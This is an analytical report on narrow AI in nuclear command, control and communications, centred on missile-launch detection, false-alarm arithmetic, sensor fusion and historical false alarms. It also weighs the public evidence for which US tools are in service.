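# Narrow AI in nuclear command, control and communications

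## Nuclear command systems and narrow AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, networks, people and procedures that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The American system, which is the best known, has grown piece by piece since the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ordinary telephone lines.

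NC3 has used computers almost from the start. In the late 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that matched up radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles to intercept them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, classifies the network as artificial intelligence by the standards of its decade. Most of the AI in nuclear command today is still narrow AI, meaning software that performs one defined task. How much AI NC3 uses, and how much of it people outside government can identify, depends first on what NC3 has to do.

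### Five functions and two demands

The US Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, lists five essential functions. In plain terms they are:

- detection, warning and attack characterization: noticing a launch and working out what is coming, from where and towards what;
- adaptive nuclear planning: preparing options for the use of nuclear weapons and revising them as the situation changes;
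- decision-making conferencing: connecting the president with advisers and commanders, who may be far apart;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces: keeping them ready and knowing their condition.

Cortino and Murphy use an older Pentagon list that covers much the same functions under different names: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. They add that in a crisis the five would overlap as people work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting inputs.

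Nuclear command systems must meet two demands, which specialists shorten to "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and they must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Features that serve the first demand are called positive control, and those that serve the second are called negative control. The two conflict because extra locks and checks make an unauthorised launch harder but also slow a legitimate one. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) quotes the analysts Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda on how states favour one or the other. A breakdown tends to leave the weapons where they are if negative control dominates, whereas a system dominated by positive control may "fail-deadly".

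If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, both demands are, strictly speaking, met, because the order is genuine and the forces that carry it out work as designed. The result is still a catastrophe. This is why so much of the argument about AI in NC3 concerns the quality of warning before any decision to launch.

### One warning in, one order out

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of launch. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missile itself later, in the middle of its flight. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how these readings are then processed, mostly by software. Signal-processing programs search the data for signs of a launch. A reading that crosses a preset threshold automatically generates an alert, though in the United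 States only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Other programs then calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compare the track with intelligence databases to help judge whether it is real.

People become heavily involved at the command centres. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, for instance, review the data and check it against other sources before they pass the warning up. For the conference with the president, decision-assistance software presents options and their consequences. The president alone decides, and has little time because an intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and detection and checking take up some of that.

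Once the president has decided, pre-programmed software composes an authenticated command signal. Emergency Action Messages, the coded orders to the forces, then go out to missile silos, bombers and submarines over several routes at once, so that the loss of one does not stop the order. These routes include land lines, satellites, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters, whose one-way signals penetrate seawater far enough to reach a submerged submarine. McDonnell and colleagues report that the United States has already automated the transmission of these messages. Software also continuously tracks the readiness of the forces, so nobody has to ask each unit in turn.

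So programs already act at nearly every stage of the loop except the decision itself. Saltini and colleagues admit a weakness in this account. Much of the system is classified, so they inferred from open literature what some of its parts do.

### Written rules and learned patterns

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines narrow AI as systems that perform specific tasks within well-defined parameters. Such a system cannot transfer its abilities from one domain to another. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks without being built separately for each one.

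Developers can make a narrow tool in two quite different ways. Suppose a satellite sensor measures the brightness of one patch of desert every second, and the tool must raise an alert if a missile takes off.

A rule-based system follows instructions that a developer wrote. Here it might need only one, such as "if brightness stays above 80 for ten seconds, raise an alert." Anyone can read that rule and predict what the system will do with any input.

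With machine learning, the developer instead collects several thousand old recordings and labels each one "launch" or "no launch". These are the training data. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It might end up with a score such as

score = 0.6 × brightness + 1.9 × rate of brightening − 0.8 × flicker

and an alert whenever the score passes a cut-off. No developer chose 0.6 or 1.9; they came out of the examples. With three such numbers a person can still follow the reasoning. As the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2024), points out, the more of them a model has, the harder it becomes to trace how an input led to an output, and the largest models have billions.

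Both versions make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alert when nothing is wrong, such as one set off by a refinery fire. A false negative is a missed event, such as a launch too faint to set off the alert. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and because attacks are so rare, even a tiny error rate adds up. If the program delivers one verdict a minute and gives a false alarm in one quiet minute in 100,000, it will give about five false alarms over the 525,600 minutes in a year. If a second sensor with the same error rate but independent errors must agree, joint false alarms drop to about one in 19,000 years. But if each sensor misses one launch in 100, a system that needs both will miss about two in 100. The American two-sensor requirement accepts a slightly higher risk of missing a launch (the "always" side) in exchange for far fewer false alarms.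 This works only if the same event does not cause false alarms in both sensors.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. If another country fields a missile whose engine burns dimmer and for less time, a learned detector may miss it because nothing in the old recordings resembles it. A written rule may miss it too, but an engineer can read the rule, see that ten seconds is too long, and change it. The learned detector has to be retrained on new examples. Developers must keep updating rules for every new situation, but SIPRI notes that few real nuclear crises exist to provide training examples. It also cites experts who expect states to stay with rule-based systems in this field because the consequences of failure are so large.

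With either kind of tool, designers can put a human in the loop, meaning that a specified action requires a person's decision. In the desert example, the alert might sound automatically, but an officer would have to confirm it before any warning left the station. The term is clear only when the action it covers is specified. In a 2025 statement that Mishra and Reiner quote, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers the warning as well as the order, but does not specify which of the automatic steps between sensor and president count as critical.

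Mishra and Reiner do not always distinguish rule-based systems from learned ones. They include rule-based systems in narrow AI, but in the same paragraph they write that narrow AI "requires extensive training", which is true of learned systems but not of rule-based ones, which follow written instructions. A reader could wrongly conclude that the old launch-detection software learns from experience, or that newer learned tools are as predictable as the old ones.

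### The IST list and its source

In the same primer, Mishra and Reiner list the uses of narrow AI tools in NC3: monitoring, detection, analysis and translation, predictive maintenance (repairing equipment when data suggest it will soon fail), improving safety margins, streamlining operations, real-time monitoring and operator training. They describe these tools as in current use ("are being utilized") and as operating within tight parameters and rules of engagement. Their only cited source for the list is the 2023 IST report by Wehsener and colleagues, which Reiner co-wrote.

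That report only partly supports the list. Its chapter on uses covers four activities (signal detection, decision support, target identification and the carrying out of orders) where AI "may be or already have been implemented to varying degrees". Its firmest statement is about automated systems that gather and analyse sensor data, which Wehsener and colleagues call one of the clearer examples of AI already in NC3. They write that the role of machine learning in early warning "remains unclear". They also state that American decision support uses AI to process and present information, citing a 2019 article by two of the report's own authors. Much of the rest describes possibilities, such as better analysis that might allow earlier detection of unusual behaviour, and analog links that may become AI-enabled. A further list, from a workshop in San Francisco, is titled "Areas of Opportunity".

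Translation, predictive maintenance and operator training do not appear in the chapter. The footnote therefore does not support the claims about them, though other evidence may exist.

Claims of this kind need sorting, and McDonnell and colleagues have a scale for it. They grade each use as "doable", "exploring", "pursuing", "implemented" or "rejected", and attach a probability to most of their judgements. Three labels are enough for most purposes:

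- *In service*: a government, or a study with specific evidence, identifies a tool that does the job now.
- *In development*: an identifiable programme, contract or trial is working towards it.
- *Proposed*: officials or analysts describe the use as possible or desirable, and nobody can point to a programme.

"Implemented" on the CNA scale corresponds to the first label and "pursuing" to the second. "Exploring" belongs with "doable" under the third, because CNA uses it only for states that have taken no concrete steps. Each label must apply to a particular method as well as a task. The United States has rule-based processing of warning data in service, but that does not mean it has machine learning in service for the same job. CNA could not tell whether the country had gone beyond older kinds of AI for warning of an attack under way.

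Applied to the IST list, and on the evidence of the 2023 report alone, the labels come out like this:

| Role in the IST list | What Wehsener and colleagues offer | Label on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated sensor systems at work; the part of machine learning "unclear" | In service for automation, proposed for machine learning |
| Monitoring, real-time monitoring | One sentence, without a source, on machine learning that helps test sensor data, communication channels and launch controls | In service, on thin evidence |
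| Analysis | AI that processes and presents information in US decision support | In service |
| Translation | Nothing | None |
| Predictive maintenance | Nothing | None |
| Safety margins | Nothing under that name; workshop experts suggested weapons security | Proposed at most |
| Streamlining operations | Faster transfer of orders, as a possibility | Proposed |
| Operator training | Nothing | None |

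### Secrecy and the American bias

Better evidence is scarce. SIPRI calls the available information on plans and practices "severely limited" and looks to the wider defence sector for clues. This scarcity also leads sources to draw on one another. Mishra and Reiner state that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI, citing SIPRI, which has the same sentence and cites CNA. The apparent agreement among three institutes therefore rests on one finding, from research CNA did between October 2021 and February 2022.

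Most public information concerns the United States because it publishes more, including posture reviews, testimony to Congress, audits and military AI strategies. The State Department also commissioned both the CNA study and the 2023 IST report. Wehsener and colleagues call "NC3 architecture" a uniquely American concept and warn against reading other countries through the American case. Horowitz (2026) argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The nine nuclear-armed states differ greatly in this ability.

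Russia's Perimetr system, which dates from the Soviet period, is meant to make retaliation possible after a devastating strike. Outsiders believe that it combines sensor readings to establish whether a nuclear attack has happened, and that people generally remain in the loop, but how much of it is automated is unclear. CNA judges it "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent on its scale) that older AI methods help Perimetr send out launch orders. It considers it equally likely that Russia uses machine learning for translation at its National Defence Management Centre, but has no evidence of AI in the part of the centre that deals with nuclear forces. Wehsener and colleagues state flatly that the Russian military uses AI mainly for early warning, but the source they cite is a Reuters story about a nuclear torpedo. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry regard the opacity and fragility of current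 models as a major constraint on using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces.

China publishes very little on AI in its nuclear operations. CNA thinks it almost certain that China already automates parts of the command of its land-based missiles, including relaying orders, and gives roughly even odds that China is pursuing AI for early warning. Saltini and colleagues think China could move quickly because its NC3 is simpler than the American and Russian systems and has no Cold War hardware to refit.

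Almost nothing is publicly known about AI in French and British nuclear command systems. French law allows documents on nuclear weapons to stay classified indefinitely. Britain's weapons are on submarines, and it keeps the technical details of its communications secret, so Wehsener and colleagues can only speculate about where AI might fit, for example in judging whether a strike has destroyed the government in London. These proposals come from outsiders and don't show what Britain plans to do.

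India plans a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and is investigating deep learning, a branch of machine learning, for radar. SIPRI cites both as examples of how machine learning could strengthen nuclear deterrence, including early warning, but does not report that either already serves India's nuclear command. Patil and Rawat (2025) also discuss how AI could influence India's arsenal. Pakistan's air force, which flies nuclear-capable aircraft, has a research centre that reportedly works on machine learning, but SIPRI could not establish whether any of that work concerns nuclear delivery. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has called for AI in nuclear torpedoes, which are weapons rather than command systems. Israel, like the other eight nuclear-armed states, has shown an interest in military AI, but none of these studies identifies a particular AI tool in its nuclear command.

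## Detecting missile launches

Launch detection has the longest public record of automation of any role on the IST list. The evidence has changed since CNA finished its research in early 2022. The US Space Force now operates a processing system that, according to its developer, uses machine learning throughout. Another machine-learning tool, from Northrop Grumman, has more detailed published figures but may never have entered service. Both fit into a sequence of steps that engineers worked out decades ago.

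### From raw signal to warning

A warning satellite carries an infrared telescope that focuses heat radiation onto a grid of detectors, which turns it into an image. Each pixel covers one patch of ground. The main American satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each circles at the rate the Earth turns and so stays above one region.

Nearly everything in the image is background, such as warm ground and sunlit cloud, which a program has to remove before a missile stands out. If the pixel covering a patch of desert has read 51, 53, 52 and 52 in the last four frames, the program estimates the background at 52. If the next four readings are 53, 60, 71 and 85, subtraction leaves 1, 8, 19 and 33. Designers also choose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the glow from the ground. The engine's exhaust then stands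 out once the missile has climbed above the thickest air. Background removal goes wrong when the scene changes in a way the program doesn't allow for. If the edge of a bright cloud drifts into the pixel, or the satellite wobbles slightly, subtraction leaves a remainder that resembles a new source of heat.

The program then counts every value above a threshold as a detection. If the threshold is 10, the 19 and the 33 are detections and the 1 and the 8 are not.

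A single detection is weak evidence of a launch, so a tracking program links detections in successive frames that could belong to one moving object. A bright point that travels ten kilometres in ten seconds and fourteen in the next ten is speeding up, whereas a gas flare stays in place. Tracking can fail by linking unrelated flickers into a false track, or by splitting one missile's path into pieces too short to count as tracks.

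In classification, the program tries to identify what the track is by comparing its speed, altitude and changing brightness with those of missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a version that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures. The program may label the launch real or false, or give a likely missile type. Errors arise when something harmless behaves like a missile, or when a new missile's behavior does not match any on file.

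Finally, a crew assesses the track and decides whether to pass on a warning. Agahi calls the current US systems semi-automated because they still rely on operators for this step.

Radar processing follows the same sequence but uses a different signal. The radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes. An echo's delay gives an object's distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. For radar, the background includes echoes from the ground, the aurora and satellites.

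### Sixty years of written rules

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) dates the designs of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to the mid-1950s. The system used written rules to detect missiles and predict where they would land. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, sent out two fan-shaped radar beams, one above the other. A rising missile crossed the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer used the two positions and the time between them to calculate the trajectory and likely point of impact. The calculation relied on the physics of a falling body, so the designers did not need data from recorded attacks.

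From 1970 the Defense Support Program satellites added infrared detection from orbit. Each satellite spun about six times a minute, scanning a given patch of ground every ten seconds, so a booster that burned for three minutes produced about eighteen readings. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, and that the military also used the satellites' sensors to detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Because the same detectors respond to a burning forest and a burning engine, much depends on the later steps that distinguish them.

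Written rules work fairly well for detecting missile launches. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, notes that traditional missiles have powerful boosters and follow predictable ballistic paths. These rules work less well for hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and appear dimmer.

Ground radars still seem to rely mostly on older methods. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operating arm, has accepted a new radar in Alaska for missile warning, and says "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms" help the radar separate lethal from non-lethal objects. That wording suggests established methods but does not confirm them. Developers have built prototype machine-learning filters to keep harmless objects out of missile-defence radar data. In August 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced a $93.7 million agreement under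 which its subsidiary SciTec will design a common digital upgrade for the ground radars. Digital signals would make it easier to add machine-learning software later.

### Northrop Grumman's false-track filter

The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) has more sensitive sensors than its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, and this creates more work for operators. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), published by the Space Force itself, reports that the service's personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or five to six real events a month. A "false alarm" here is a false track that reaches an operator's screen, not a false warning to the president.

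In 2022 a team led by Anita McCorvey, who manages the upkeep of the warning satellites, won $3 million in an internal Space Force competition for a project to reduce false tracks. The project, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, had a total budget of $5.4 million, and Northrop Grumman develops the software. The software works at the classification step and leaves the existing processing algorithms in place. It uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false in real time. Northrop Grumman's product page *Ground Systems* lists the training data as archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false.

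The filter removed 80 per cent of false tracks and discarded no real events in the proof-of-concept study, which used more than 100,000 tracks. Northrop Grumman reports 70 per cent on its web page. An 80 per cent reduction would leave an operator with about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200.

How reassuring the zero is depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not say. If a filter handles *n* real tracks without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, about one real track in 1,200, it contained only about 83 real tracks, and the filter might still miss up to 3.6 per cent of real launches. If half the tracks were real, the bound would be 0.006 per cent.

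The descriptions also leave some doubt about what happens to a track the filter rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which implies that people never see some of them. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNet, a defence-technology news site, in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator. An alert crew can catch a missile wrongly labelled as false only if it stays on the screen, but showing every track saves operators less work. Perhaps the final design would have hidden the most obvious false tracks and flagged the rest.

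Stengel also said that whenever another country modifies a weapon or fields a new one, the developers have to add it to the training scenarios. Until they do, the filter is exposed to distribution shift.

The Space Force planned to accept the software by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the year for operational use. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that this happened. In November 2026, Agahi still described the tool as something Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, with benefits that would follow "if successful". It is probably best described as "in development", though there is real doubt about whether the work continues. The new ground system that is replacing the old SBIRS processing may have made the tool obsolete, but that is a guess.

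### The new ground system and the low-orbit satellites

The new system is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE, which processes data from several generations of warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado was evaluating it when Iran fired missiles at Israel in April 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*. On 23 September 2025 the squadron accepted FORGE's main data-processing software for operational use.

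SciTec (2025), which developed that software, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says it makes the system much more sensitive, so that crews can detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. The customers don't mention AI when describing the same delivery. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, stresses better sensor processing and faster detection, and Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses it, stresses speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattack. SciTec had a product to promote, and "throughout the stack" could mean anything from a large neural network working on raw images to a small sorting tool near the end. But SciTec built the software and should know what is in it, so this report counts machine learning in missile warning as in service, based on the developer's claim, which doesn't specify what each step does.

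*Sense, Make Sense, Win* (Sodders, written around spring 2025) explains that the squadron's operations centre, which uses FORGE, provides regional awareness and technical intelligence, but another unit, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, runs the round-the-clock national warning mission. FORGE was due to support that mission by early 2027. In October 2026, *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith) reported that SciTec had added new infrared data from geosynchronous orbit.

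Some of the processing is also moving from the ground to satellites. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low Earth orbit, partly to follow hypersonic weapons that satellites in higher orbits cannot easily track. According to GAO, a processor on board each tracking satellite will analyze the raw image, pick out possible missiles, and form two-dimensional tracks that record each object's position, motion across the field of view and brightness. It will then convert each track into a standard message and transmit it to the ground.

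Removing the background is harder from low orbit. A low satellite moves over the ground at more than six kilometres a second, so the program must work out how far the scene has shifted before it subtracts the last frame from the current one. Any small error leaves false bright edges along coastlines and clouds. Each satellite also has a given area in view for only about ten minutes, so a long track has to pass from one satellite to the next. Either written rules or learned methods could do this work, and GAO describes the sequence without specifying which the contractors use. If only the finished track message reaches the ground, nobody there can check the raw image for a missile that the on-board threshold excluded. GAO warned in January 2026 that the agency was overestimating the readiness of some critical technology, so this processing belongs under "in development".

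Across the whole sequence, the evidence for the United States looks like this:

| Step | Written rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Background removal and threshold | In service for decades | In service for regional warning, on SciTec's word |
| Track formation | In service since BMEWS | In service for regional warning, on SciTec's word |
| Classification | In service since BMEWS | In service for regional warning, on SciTec's word; Northrop Grumman's filter in development |
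| Final assessment | Crews decide | No documented use |

### Choosing the threshold

SciTec advertises sensitivity and Northrop Grumman advertises fewer false tracks. A small invented example puts numbers on the trade-off between the two.

Suppose a program gives every event a score. Harmless events average 40 and launches average 100, and both scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The sensors record 10,000 harmless events a year. Each possible cut-off then gives a pair of error rates:

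| Cut-off | False alarms a year | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 228 | 0.003% |
| 70 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 77 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 83 | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| 90 | 0.003 | 16% |

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of launches detected against the share of harmless events that set off an alarm at each cut-off. Changing the cut-off only moves the system along this curve. Raising it from 77 to 83 cuts false alarms to about a twelfth but quadruples missed launches.

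To reduce one type of error without increasing the other, the designers need a new curve, which requires better information, such as a sharper sensor or an additional feature that separates missiles from everything else. If a new feature raises the average launch score from 100 to 110, a cut-off of 87 misses the same 1.1 per cent of launches as before, but false alarms drop from about one a year to about one in 77 years. Machine learning is attractive mainly because it can achieve this kind of improvement by combining dozens of weak clues that no engineer could weigh by hand. A claim of higher sensitivity without a false-alarm figure could describe either a better curve or just a lower cut-off.

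How much a missed missile matters depends on the attack. If a hundred missiles rise at once and the program misses each one independently with a probability of 1.1 per cent, it will almost certainly detect at least ninety. A designer worried only about a massive strike could therefore set a high cut-off. This would be riskier against a single missile from a submarine, because one miss would hide the whole attack. It would also be riskier against a force of missiles that all use an unfamiliar engine, because the misses would no longer be independent and the program may miss many of them together.

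### What one alarm is worth

The row for a cut-off of 77 roughly matches a case with round numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless events a year, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack in any year, and a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. The system would then average one false alarm a year and about one real alarm every 1,000 years, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 1 in 1,000.

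Expected false alarms a year = 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

Expected true alarms a year = 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099

Share of alarms that are real = 0.00099 / (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.1%

If about one event in 10 million is an attack, a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 10,000 will produce alarms that are false about 999 times in 1,000. The false alarms dominate because attacks are so rare, not because the detector is faulty.

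If a better classifier cuts false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.00099 / (0.1 + 0.00099), or about 1 per cent. Detecting every launch without reducing false alarms would leave it at about 0.1 per cent. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives in strategic warning by combining data from several sensors. The arithmetic suggests where the benefit of fewer false positives would lie. A single alarm would still deserve deep suspicion, but a frightening night would come once a decade instead of once a year, and each such night is a chance for somebody to make a terrible mistake. (Crews who rarely meet a false alarm may also question the next one less.)

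The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which no sensor measures. If the chance of attack during one week of a grave crisis is 1 in 100, the software can be expected to produce 0.019 false alarms that week, from about 192 harmless events, and 0.0099 true ones. With the same software, the crisis therefore raises the probability that an alarm is real from 0.1 to about 34 per cent, far more than the tenfold improvement in the classifier did. Agahi makes the related point that detecting a launch differs from judging a threat, which takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

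### Testing without an attack

No country has ever fired a nuclear missile salvo at another, so developers have no recording of the event that the system is meant to detect. They have to use data from missile tests, space launches, regional wars and simulations instead.

Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the SBIRS satellites, reports that they gave warning of hundreds of missiles launched at Israel in 2024. Data like that can test a claim of 99 per cent detection, since about 300 launches without a miss would support it at 95 per cent confidence. But the result would apply only to the kinds of missile in the sample, which don't include intercontinental missiles launched together from silos or submarines.

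New sensors start with much less data on missile launches than older ones. The first low-orbit tracking satellites began launching in April 2023. A year later, none had yet been in position to observe a missile launch (Albon, 2024, *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*).

False-alarm rates are easier to measure because harmless events are plentiful, but the rates that matter are extremely low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tenfold improvement in the example, a tool would have to process 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. At 10,000 events a year, that would take 30 years, and showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 3,000 years. Replaying an archive of past events is faster, if the archive is large enough and the developers have not used it for training.

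Simulations supplement records of real launches by generating artificial ones from models of engines, trajectories and weather. They can test whether software copes with 500 tracks at once, which no archive can, but not whether the models are right. If the designers are wrong about how a rival's new engine burns, the simulated missile and the detector will share the error, and the detector will pass the test anyway.

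The detection rate therefore remains unmeasured against an opponent who has kept a missile's signature secret or is trying to mislead the sensors. McDonnell and colleagues list shortcomings in training data and hostile action against AI systems among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk. The false-alarm rate during a war is also unmeasured, and fires, explosions, jamming and conventional missiles would then make the background very different from the peacetime archive. Written rules have these gaps too, but a rule derived from the physics of rocket flight depends less on past examples than a learned classifier does.

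### The Moon in 1960 and the clouds in 1983

On 5 October 1960, the Thule radar, which had only just begun operating, picked up the rising Moon and reported it as objects coming over the horizon. Displays at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed the highest threat level, and accounts of the episode usually say the computer gave a 99.9 per cent certainty of attack. Officers had reason to doubt the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

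The error came early in the sequence, in the measurement of distance. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and the program matches each echo to the most recent pulse. That works for anything within 6,000 kilometres. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.57 seconds to return, by which time the radar has sent 64 more pulses. It arrives 0.01 seconds after the latest one, and the program calculates a distance of 1,500 kilometres. (The pulse interval is illustrative; the mechanism is the real one.)

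A higher threshold would not have filtered out the Moon's echoes, because they were strong. A classifier that relied on speed and altitude might not have helped either, since a wrong distance would have corrupted both inputs. But the echoes lasted much longer than a missile's would have, and an almanac gives the Moon's position for every minute of the year, so one written rule is enough to exclude it. Engineers soon changed the system to reject lunar echoes. A learned filter could have done the same after training on a few months of recordings that included moonrises, but the station had just opened and had no such recordings.

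The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites that had entered service only the year before. Their designers had them view American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of bright ground. That night the Sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The computer reported one launch from the United States and then four more, with its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, judged the alarm false and reported it as such.

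A better classifier probably could have recognized the 1983 Soviet alarm as false. Sunlight on a cloud brightens and fades differently from a burning engine, and it does not climb along a missile's path. The same alignment of sun, cloud and satellite recurs around the equinoxes, so a few autumns of data would have supplied examples, but the Soviet Union did not have them at the time.

In later interviews, Petrov said that he distrusted the new system, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Missile tracking data does not contain that last piece of information. If the five missiles had been real but launched by accident or without authority, a perfect classifier would have labelled them correctly, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to work out why they had been launched.

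In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. A system better at rejecting false tracks would not have prevented the alert, because the radars were tracking a real rocket.

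## Combining sensor data and analysing intelligence

When one sensor raises an alarm, officers check whether another has detected the same thing. Sensor fusion software can do much of this checking before anyone looks at a screen, by combining readings from several sensors into one estimate or picture. Other tools search satellite images for launchers or submarines that have moved, or add up signs that a rival is preparing for war, which might give days of warning instead of minutes. The public evidence is strongest for fusion, though nearly all of it comes from air defence.

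### From many readings to one track

Suppose two radars track an aircraft flying east at 250 metres a second. Radar A reports the aircraft's position at noon, and radar B reports it four seconds later, when the aircraft has moved a kilometre. To compare the two reports, the fusion program moves the position from A a kilometre east. Each radar measures distance and direction from its own site, so the program also converts these measurements into positions on a shared map. If B's clock is wrong, or somebody has entered B's location incorrectly, one aircraft can appear on the screen as two.

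Next, the program decides which readings belong to the same object, a step called association. Suppose that, after alignment, sensor A places the aircraft 100 kilometres east of a reference point, with a typical error of 1 kilometre, and sensor B places it 103 kilometres east, with a typical error of 2 kilometres. The typical error in the difference is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 kilometres. Two readings of one aircraft could easily differ by 3 kilometres, so the program joins them. If the readings were 9 kilometres apart, it would start a second track. Association fails when objects are closer together than the sensors' errors. The program may merge two bombers in close formation into one track, or swap their identities as they cross.

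The program then combines the joined readings, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the typical error, which is 1 for A and 0.25 for B:

Position = (1 × 100 + 0.25 × 103) / 1.25 = 100.6 kilometres

Typical error = 1 / √1.25 ≈ 0.9 kilometres

The result is slightly more precise than A alone, but only if the two radars' errors are independent. If both use a map that is wrong by five kilometres, the average is wrong by five kilometres too, but the program still reports an error of 0.9.

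Written formulas can handle all of this. Machine learning helps mostly with the judgements around the formulas, such as which echoes are clouds.

### Pathfinder and its successor

Mishra and Reiner's main example of fusion in nuclear early warning is Pathfinder, a system built for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. They write that it can fuse data from more than 300 sensors. The figure comes from Mike Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon organisation that adapts commercial technology for military use. It appears in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021). The figure is for the software's capacity, and Pathfinder may have taken in less data on any given day.

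The Pathfinder prototype cost about $3.5 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it combined live radar feeds, the position signals that aircraft broadcast, flight plans and weather data. A single feed could produce 400 to 500 million records a day, which staff had previously searched by hand. Pathfinder matched readings from the same object, used machine learning to filter out weather, and showed the resulting tracks on a common display.

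Pathfinder's best-known test used data from the day in 2015 when a man landed a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, in the middle of Washington. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD, said that no single system had fully detected it at the time. When the team ran the data through Pathfinder, the aircraft was easy to detect. The test is fair evidence that fusion can detect an aircraft from several weak readings. But the team already knew there was something to find, and neither account gives the number of birds or balloons that would have set off an alert at the same settings. The evidence on speed is also mixed. Operators have roughly 12 minutes to decide about a suspected air attack. Brown said that Pathfinder had saved them minutes of that time, but Colonel Ross Morrell, who directed the project, could offer no metrics in late 2020 to show that it worked faster.

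Pathfinder also watched for aircraft, not ballistic missiles, and GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes it as a prototype for air defence. Bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, so tracking them is part of nuclear warning in a broad sense, but Mishra and Reiner's account suggests a closer connection than their source supports.

VanHerck said in early 2021 that NORAD's air defence sectors were already using Pathfinder, and the Air Force had signed a production contract worth up to $100 million over five years. Janes reports that Canada contributed about $5 million. By January 2023, the Air Force was planning a larger system called Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), which would build on Pathfinder and replace the sectors' old command software. GAO noted that CBC2 was also meant to take in feeds from missile-defence and missile-warning systems, which would bring it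 closer to NC3.

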